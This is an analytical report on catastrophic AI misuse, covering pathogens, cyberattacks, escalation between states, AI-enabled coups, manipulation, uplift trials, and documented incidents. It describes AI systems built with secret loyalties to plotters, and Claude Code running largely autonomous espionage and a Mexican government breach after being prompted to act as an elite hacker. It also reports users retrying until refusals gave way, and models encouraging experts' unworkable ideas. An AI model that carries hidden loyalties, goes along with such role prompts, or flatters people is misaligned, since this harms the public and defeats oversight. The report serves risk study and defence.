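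Amodei thinks the best objection is that people may not use an ability just because they have it. An epidemic might infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and most of them may lack the patience for months of careful work. He replies that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient, and that one person with a rare motive is enough. He would still bet that an attack won't happen immediately once one becomes widely possible. A 2022 article in CTC Sentinel judged that COVID-19 had probably discouraged most terrorist groups from biological weapons, but might have encouraged apocalyptic cults and some extremists, the groups that matter most to Bostrom's argument.

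AI could also make ordinary attacks deadlier, which would reduce the appeal of exotic ones. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that knowledge, planning and logistics explain much of the difference between small attacks and large ones such as the Paris attacks, which killed 130 people. AI can help with all three. Deadlier ordinary attacks may be the more likely effect on terrorism, but it would take about 770 attacks on the scale of Paris to pass 100,000 deaths.

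### Shared software

A cyberattack can spread widely because thousands of organisations depend on the same programs. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. American officials put its cost at about 10 billion dollars, a tenth of the financial threshold in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

AI might make software flaws easier to find and let a small group direct hundreds of agents at once, like those that broke into Hugging Face. But to keep essential services down, an attacker also has to outlast the engineers, who can disconnect machines, restore backups and run some equipment by hand. Organisations also configure the same software differently, so an attack that works on one hospital may fail on another.

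This is why a cyberattack could cause enormous losses without many deaths. Amodei expects AI-led attacks to become an unprecedented threat to computer systems, but thinks they are far less likely than biological attacks to kill many people. The most useful defences are prompt repairs, separated networks, offline copies and enough variety in software that one flaw does not expose everyone.

### Escalation between states

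Governments already have weapons that can kill millions, so AI could contribute to a world war just by changing their reasons for using them. In the worst case, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", the side that attacks first survives and the other does not.

Suppose a leader thinks that a rival will attack with probability *q*. The leader's country loses *D* if it waits and the rival attacks, and loses *F* if it attacks first. Attacking first looks less costly when

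*qD* > *F*.

If the rival can always retaliate in full, *F* is about as large as *D*, and no value of *q* below 1 justifies an attack. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, *F* might be a tenth of *D*, and a *q* of 10 per cent would be enough to justify one. Each leader can guess that the other is making the same calculation, which raises *q* on both sides.

During the Cold War, submarines helped to prevent a nuclear first strike because neither superpower could expect to find and destroy them all. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some technology had made submarines easy to track. An AI system that located them from sensor data could do this, if such a system proved possible. AI might also help militaries choose targets faster and coordinate large numbers of drones. But it could not easily make a government certain that no enemy weapons would survive, because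 nobody can rehearse a first strike against a real opponent.

The best defence against such a war, whether it would begin through misuse or an unforeseen malfunction, is to keep retaliatory forces secure and give leaders time to check a warning before they act. Bostrom also recommends building stronger ways to settle international disputes while relations are fairly peaceful.

### Seizing power and keeping it

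A coup has traditionally needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse, and anyone the plotters approach might expose them. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or informing. The chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to cooperate, the chance is about 60 per cent. Real people's choices are not independent, because they watch what others do, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

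*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report from the research group Forethought, identifies three risk factors for this danger. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others trust, so that an army unknowingly relied on software that would side with the plotters. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. A post presenting the report rates the risk as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected.

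Plotters would face different obstacles depending on their position. A president has legal authority and command of the armed forces, but would need AI systems that will carry out unlawful orders. An AI company's leaders may control the AI systems, but Amodei points out that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. They would probably need allies in government or a way to take over the government's systems.

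*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines how hacking could enable a coup, a route that Forethought described. Once armed forces rely widely on fully autonomous weapons, a group with superior hacking ability could disable some of them and seize control of others during a constitutional crisis. It would not have to defeat the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with few troops and excellent timing when other forces did not intervene. According to the post, this route has become more relevant since Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale. The route still depends on governments deploying such weapons widely without securing them well.

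*Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice about global problems, uses an invented scenario to show how a group could gain exclusive access to advanced AI. In the scenario, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and progress accelerates sharply. A lead that would once have lasted months might then become too large for rivals to close. The scenario illustrates how exclusive access could arise but is not evidence that it will.

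Seizing power is easier than keeping it, because authoritarian governments can fall when soldiers refuse to fire, opponents organise in secret, allies defect or a ruler dies without an accepted heir. Amodei's main concerns about AI and autocracy involve tools that could reduce several of these weaknesses. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse orders, AI surveillance could read a whole population's messages and identify dissenters, and personalised propaganda might persuade people to tolerate repression they would otherwise resist. AI does not by itself settle who succeeds a ruler, and a ruler who relies on it must still trust the people who maintain it.

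For the harm to become global, control has to extend beyond one country. Amodei fears that a state with far superior AI could outmanoeuvre every other, and the Forethought report also suggests that the dynamics of a national coup could let someone take over the world. This would require a very large lead in AI. If several powers had comparable systems, or if nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, the more likely result would be one or more lasting dictatorships. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI. He has an interest in that ranking because he heads an American AI company, although he also includes AI companies in it.

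Power can also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that gradual changes could leave a small elite in control of the world's political and economic decisions. Rising inequality and a public less able to understand events could weaken opposition, and courts would have no single act to stop. Some of this would not count as misuse, because the people who benefit might not intend or foresee the result.

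Several defences aim at particular steps. Hadshar suggests giving more than one branch of government access to the best AI systems, so that a president would not have sole access. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties and requiring several independent authorisations before military systems take extreme actions. Inspection is more uncertain than requiring authorisations, because its methods still have to be developed and would have to find loyalties that skilled people had tried to hide.

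### Slow changes in belief

Manipulation on a global scale would take sustained effort rather than a single release. A government or company would have to reach many people, change their beliefs, and maintain the change while friends, journalists and rivals told them otherwise. AI clearly helps with the first step, since it can write a different message for each person at little cost. Amodei expects future systems to go much further by getting to know their users over years and shaping all their opinions. He infers this partly from people who have become attached to AI companions or developed delusions after long use. Those cases suggest that AI can strongly influence some people, but they are weak evidence that it could indoctrinate most of a population.

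AI helps less with the later steps. Attention is limited, rival groups can use the same tools, and people often hold a belief without acting on it. Independent news sources and freedom to choose among AI systems would make it harder for one message to dominate. Hadshar also favours AI tools that help people make sense of the world, although these could mislead if one group controlled them.

Manipulation would probably do the most damage by weakening defences against other threats. People who distrust health officials may refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, and a public convinced that its opponents are traitors may accept a coup.

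### Where defence keeps up

AI also strengthens many defences, so its net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders can get results from it sooner. Amodei thinks defence is at a serious disadvantage in biology. A pathogen spreads on its own, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require millions of people to act quickly. If cases double every five days, a response that begins ten days earlier faces only a quarter as many cases. AI might shorten vaccine design by ten days, but this helps patients only if trials, factories and clinics can also start ten days sooner.

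He is more hopeful about cybersecurity. A system that finds flaws can help a software company fix them before criminals discover them, and a fix can reach many machines quickly. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment may lag because they cannot always install fixes without interrupting service. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Anthropic limited access to Mythos until it could resolve the model's risks. Such a delay can give defenders time to prepare if attackers do not soon get an equally capable model elsewhere.

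Defensive military technology can be dangerous. Bostrom notes that a large force of missiles in hardened silos protects its owner's ability to retaliate, but might also allow a first strike against a rival. The rival cannot tell from the hardware which use the owner intends.

Developers can also try to stop their models from giving dangerous help. Anthropic uses a separate filter to block answers related to biological weapons, and Amodei reports that it accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. A competitor could save that money by leaving the filter out, and Amodei doubts that voluntary action can solve the problem. Safeguards are already uneven. Bergen cites research by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third of 27 models gave real help with making or planning a mass-casualty weapon.

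The hardest conflict is between preventing terrorism and preventing the concentration of power. Restricting a dangerous model keeps it from terrorists but leaves its owner with an ability that nobody else has. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a later version of the forum post on Mythos, raises this concern about Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations. It accepts that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, but objects to one private firm deciding which infrastructure to protect and whom to trust. Wider access would weaken that control but give more people the means to attack.

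Bostrom's remedy raises a more extreme form of the same trade-off, described in Martin's taxonomy, between preventing terrorism and preventing dictatorship. He thinks a general ability to survive black-ball inventions would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, possibly including constant surveillance everywhere. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and prompt software repairs avoid this trade-off because they reduce the damage without giving anyone power over other people, so they are a better place to start, even though they cannot stop every attack.

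### Which forms reach the thresholds most directly

The ranking below orders the forms of misuse by how many further events would have to follow the attack before it became a catastrophe, starting with the fewest. A form that needs few further events can still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

| Rank | Form | Thresholds within reach | What must still happen after the initial act |
|---|---|---|---|
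| 1 | Contagious disease | All three death thresholds | Infection outpaces the response |
| 2 | War between nuclear powers | Possibly all three death thresholds | Governments choose to escalate |
| 3 | Seizure of power | Intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Control lasts and reaches far beyond one country |
| 4 | Cyberattack | More than 100 billion dollars in losses | Disruption spreads widely and resists repair |
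| 5 | Manipulation | Intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Beliefs stay changed and many people act on them |

Disease ranks first because, once started, it spreads without anyone having to decide to continue the harm. It is also the only route to 800 million deaths that a small group could in principle start. War ranks second. The weapons already exist, but leaders on at least one side must decide to use them, and they have strong reasons not to. Non-contagious biological weapons and chemical weapons would rank far below both unless a state used them on a very large scale.

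Seizure of power ranks third because a coup in one country could succeed completely without being a global catastrophe. Its rank depends more than any other on how people weigh lasting oppression against deaths. Anyone who thinks, as Saeri and colleagues suggested, that lasting authoritarian rule may be far worse than a million deaths could reasonably rank it above war.

A cyberattack would rank first if the threshold were purely financial, since the NotPetya malware caused losses worldwide within days. To kill 100,000 people, an attack would have to disable power, water or medical care until substitutes ran out. Manipulation ranks last because it depends on the longest series of human choices, and people can change their minds at any point.

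## Controlled experiments on what AI adds to an attacker's ability

Researchers can partly test whether AI gives people skills they lack by setting harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack and measuring how well people or AI systems do them. So far, AI has helped novices a great deal with biology questions on a screen, but much less with laboratory work. In hacking, the newest systems can do most of the work themselves.

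### Testing a model and testing people

The cheaper method is to test a model alone, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked seven AI models to choose suitable biological design software for a job, and then to run two such programs. Many scored about 80 per cent when a question named a function, such as designing a protein, but all did worse when it described a realistic project. Most could run the programs on some attempts but not reliably, often because they mishandled data.

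Company models also refused many of the riskier requests, so a low score can reflect a safeguard, which a determined user might get round, rather than a lack of ability. A high score can overstate how much the model would help an attacker. The model can produce the right answer, but a novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong reply, or may be unable to carry out a correct one. A search engine might also have served just as well.

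Measuring uplift itself requires human participants. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who gets AI, so the two groups should be alike on average in talent and motivation. The difference between the success rates with AI (*p*′) and without it (*p*) estimates the uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) and found methodological problems at every stage. One remedy they describe is a shared library of standard tasks, which would make results easier to compare.

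### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has run the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

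Seventy-six participants were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

Together, the five tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The virus was harmless, and the organisers kept the tasks biologically unrelated so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Participants knew the goal of each task but had no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged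 the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

The main measure was completion of three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

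The interval is wide because very few people finished. The organisers had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and outside forecasters had also expected much higher rates than the trial produced. To detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent by the same statistical standards, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group.

The result is more informative about absolute uplift. A rough calculation from the same counts puts AI's effect between a loss of 9 percentage points and a gain of 6. That makes the gain of about 22 points in the organisers' plan very unlikely, at least for novices using those models for eight weeks.

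Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range to which their model assigns 95 per cent of the probability, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). This was a post-hoc analysis, not one planned before the trial. Analysts who choose a method after seeing the data can unintentionally favour one that finds an effect, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned one would, though the alternative models they tried gave similar pooled figures.

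AI also seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets past an early step has a better chance at all the later ones. A modest advantage at the start can therefore show up many times.

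The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, but excluding the rest loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

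The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies had some interest in a reassuring result. But the organisers registered their main measure in advance, and the analysts wrote their analysis code before they knew who had used AI, so there was little opportunity to bias the result.

### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

The trial gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written instructions cannot replace tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching a procedure shows people things that text leaves out. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

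The pattern across the tasks fits the argument less well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the organisers expected novices to struggle with it, but more than half of those without AI managed it. Assembling the DNA was much harder than planned, and part of the difficulty was intellectual. Participants had to work out which fragments and chemicals they needed, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

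Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the American think tank RAND, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?* They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

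Chatbots can't teach manual lab skills, so more accurate models would change little if those skills were the novices' main obstacle, but they could help more if bad advice was a large part of the problem. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, thinks models released since then are less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences, Hindustan Times reports. This is a reason for more caution in applying the 2025 result to current systems.

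Another possibility is that the participants used the models badly. Some hardly used them at all, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a model might have been able to diagnose a failing experiment from a photograph. But people who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. More practice might still help, because even the heavy users may not have used the models well.

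None of this tests the kind of production problems that delayed the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan for years. The participants worked with small samples in a laboratory that other people had built and stocked. Tacit knowledge could be a minor obstacle at that scale but a serious one for anyone trying to set up a secret laboratory or produce a weapon in quantity.

### Questions on a screen

AI helped novices far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people biology problems from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or Scale AI. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one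 task, either with AI or without it.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making them 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

An odds ratio above 1 overstates the relative increase in accuracy because odds rise faster than probabilities. Going from 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent multiplies accuracy by about 3.5, which is still a large effect.

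The best-known of the eight benchmarks is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. To get a question right, a person must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts on a list of four statements, and much less often on longer lists. Novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI, which may be little better than guessing, and 27.7 per cent with it. Expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent without AI, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

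Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a related test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, so many novices would have done better by submitting the model's answers unchanged. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about the same as teams of top virologists.

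The novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When they said they were completely confident, participants with AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time, and those without AI about 35 per cent. In a laboratory, this overconfidence could waste weeks of work.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards of 2025 hardly hindered this kind of use. That seems right for isolated benchmark questions, but a person planning an attack might ask a series of questions that reveals more about their purpose.

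The study has weaknesses that a larger trial could avoid. The multiple-choice results, including those on the Virology Capabilities Test, come mainly from the ten non-scientists. A few people found some of the public benchmark questions online, and the researchers relied partly on trust to stop the comparison group from using AI elsewhere. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test.

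### Why the biology results point in different directions

The table compares success rates or average scores from the two biology studies. The last column is the figure with AI divided by the figure without it.

| Task | Study | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
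| Virology Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62, well below the ratios for the two tests of virology and pathogens. The two studies also used similar models, the leading systems of mid-2025.

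A better explanation is that someone taking a test can copy a correct answer and score full marks without understanding it, whereas someone growing cells has to turn advice into many careful actions over several weeks, and one contaminated dish can undo them all. Laboratory work also exposes errors that a novice would never notice on paper. If a model makes a persuasive case for the wrong DNA fragment, for example, the experiment still fails.

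The last row of the table suggests another reason. In that task, participants in both conditions received the published paper describing the method they needed, and AI gave them no measurable advantage. Zhang and colleagues think this is because finding the paper had been the difficult part. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But the result fits the idea that AI helps novices most when they lack information that already exists. If so, a person with a good textbook or an experienced friend would gain less.

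The questions in the screen-based study resemble planning and troubleshooting, and the tasks in the laboratory trial resemble execution. A novice needs to succeed at both, so much better planning does little for someone who keeps failing at the laboratory work. The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about whether a novice could make a virus with the AI of 2025. The screen-based study is better evidence about how easily people can now get specialist advice, which could matter more to someone who already has laboratory skills.

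### From chatbots to hacking agents

Hacking takes place on a computer, so AI can carry out an attack as well as advise on it. The British government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people three sets of linked hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half of the participants could use AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

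AI raised the completion rate on the easiest set of challenges by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder sets, with or without AI, so those sets provided little evidence about uplift. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills or the motivation to continue.

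Safeguards slowed participants down but did not stop them. Half of the participants with access to AI encountered refusals, and 40 per cent of those who did needed three or more further attempts.

RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer systems had solved all the challenges. They used Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models write and run software for the user, with two models released in 2026. Claude Code took less than an hour on each challenge, while the people in the trial had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours. The total cost was under 20 dollars. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

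No novices took part in the retest, so it does not measure uplift directly. But the usual objection to testing a model alone, that a novice could not use its answers, is much weaker when the system acts on them itself. The user has to do little more than install the program and describe a goal. The attempts were not all independent, because in at least one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system.

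The RAND challenges were also easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the systems. The AI Security Institute uses a longer exercise, in which a model has to attack a simulated network in 32 steps. The length makes the exercise much harder because errors accumulate. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, and no second attempts, would complete all 32 steps only about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³²). At 98 per cent per step, it would finish about 52 per cent of the time. Modest gains in reliability can therefore greatly increase the success rate of long attacks, which may partly explain why hacking ability can seem to arrive suddenly.

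Sperisen and colleagues think that even simulated networks may soon be too easy, citing the institute's report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They want tests with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. These tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Meanwhile, the Hugging Face intrusion provides some evidence, since AI agents got into a working company's systems and stayed there over a weekend. But this was one case, and a better-guarded bank or power company might have stopped them.

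The trial with 2025 chatbots is therefore now a poor guide to what a novice hacker can do. The retest justifies more concern about systems with known, unrepaired flaws, which unskilled people can probably already attack. It provides much less evidence about the ability to keep a country's infrastructure out of action.

### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion can measure the outcome directly, because changing a person's mind about an ordinary topic is safe enough to try. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

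The donations are more telling than people's reports that they had changed their minds, because donating costs them money. This experiment also tested AI against experts, whereas the ones in biology and hacking gave AI to novices. If software can outdo experts at persuasion, an organisation without skilled persuaders could still run an effective campaign and hold thousands of conversations at once.

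These experiments strengthen the evidence that AI can persuade individuals, but they do not show that anyone could use it to change what a whole population believes. A single donation shows that an effect lasted long enough for someone to give money, but not that it would last for months.

### What the trials leave out

Trials take so long that companies often replace the models before the results come out. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organiser of the Active Site trial counted four launches of leading models while it ran. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year. Finding people who could run it was a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost, which was comparable to that of some biology benchmarks. The organiser suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies do in between.

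As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year, according to Hindustan Times. Companies' own claims provide some evidence in the meantime. Anthropic said in August that its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic was both advertising the model and admitting a danger, so it is hard to say which way its interests would bias the claim. Outperforming experts on these tasks also doesn't show that the model can help a novice complete them in a laboratory.

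Law and ethics impose a more permanent limit. Making parts of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers at Microsoft designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to test whether the sequences could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After a warning that others might interpret making the sequences as weapons development, the researchers made none, so they could not check whether the sequences would work.

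Substitute tasks can make a real attack look easier or harder than it would be. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials secretly, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, more money and help from colleagues. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

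Most of the trials also involve novices, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more from AI. Anthropic has tested this with PhD-level experts. Those who used its models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet. Yet every plan contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. In another Anthropic test, the models tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas.

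These results suggest that AI can save experts time without making them reliable. They don't cover the most worrying case, in which a group of specialists works together on something new. The METR post points out that such a trial would be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when nobody has done the task before.

Averages can also miss the few people who matter most. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could make a dangerous pathogen with AI, and none could without it. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would have a 93 per cent chance of recording no successes. If 10,000 novices with AI tried outside the laboratory, about ten would succeed.

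## Records of actual misuse

Records of actual misuse show what people have tried to do with AI, rather than what experiments suggest they could do. AI companies are best placed to observe misuse because requests to the models they host pass through their systems. Other records come from security firms, journalists, police and governments. Together, these sources have documented a great deal of AI-assisted theft and espionage and some suspicious uses of AI in biology, but no mass-casualty attack attributed to AI.

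### How a case enters the record

A developer's threat report often starts with an automated filter flagging an account. Investigators then examine the user's activity, ban the account if it broke the rules, and publish a few of the most striking cases. Anthropic (2025) described a dedicated team for this work, and OpenAI publishes similar reports. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, from which OpenAI learned of a much larger effort.

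Investigators outside the AI companies find other cases. According to Check Point, a security vendor, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security recovered material from an attacker's servers that showed how the attacker had hacked several Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported the hack on 25 February 2026. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a database that turns press reports into incident records, has the same date. A week later ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, issued a notice titled *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026). The news story, database entry and government notice all appear to rest on Gambit's investigation rather than confirm the hack independently.

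Incident databases can also mix misuse with tests. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) concerns experts whom AI companies had hired to question their chatbots, while its *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) concerns members of the public. The second entry's AI-generated summary describes the chatbots' instructions as accurate, but the newspaper story behind it reported only that experts had judged some of them accurate. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but a rising number of entries could reflect more press coverage or more testing as easily as more misuse.

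### A year of banned accounts

A few cases can't show a trend, so Anthropic's investigators also analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They chose accounts with enough detail to code, so the sample was not random. They summarised each user's activity, identified the techniques in each summary, and matched them to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

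Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) had used AI to develop malware. Most of the activity came early in an attack, such as writing tools and hiding them from security software. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Users also moved towards work inside victims' networks. Searches for valid accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

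The score adds its parts instead of multiplying them, so a beginner who accidentally produces a working computer worm can score points without any harmful intent. This helps a company decide which accounts deserve attention, but the score only loosely measures danger and is not the probability that an attack will succeed. It also counts the model's contribution. Anthropic released better models during the year, so the same criminals making the same requests could have scored higher by the end of the year.

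Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The odds that an account in the sample was one of the riskier ones went from 0.50 (0.335/0.665) to 1.28 (0.561/0.439). If better detection explained all of this, and the true share of riskier accounts stayed at 33.5 per cent, those accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change in six months, though a team that was learning what to look for might manage it. Part of the rise is probably real. Their claim that the number of riskier users is growing has less support, because the size of the sample depended on which accounts they could code.

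Users' skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). This fits the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, in which AI agents completed hacking challenges with almost no expert guidance.

### How much of the hacking AI did

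One campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A state-sponsored group had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that the model could carry out attacks itself. The group broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic reports that Claude ran the commands, exploited flaws, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and that people had to step in only at a few key moments. The group's main technical contribution was the software around the model, which let it link one stage of an attack to the next. The group used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk users did, so counting techniques alone would not have shown what made it dangerous.

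The Mexican campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, and took about 150 gigabytes of data. AI generated and executed roughly 75 per cent of the commands run remotely on the agencies' systems, according to TechRadar's account of Gambit's findings. A wiki page on *Gambit Security* lists 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands executed by AI, or about five commands per prompt. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) notes that the attacker also used manual techniques.

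OpenAI's part in the breach is disputed. *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, in Security Boulevard, reports that Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said ChatGPT had produced thousands of reports telling the operator which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI said its tools had refused the user's requests. Unless the two companies mean different requests, at least one account is incomplete.

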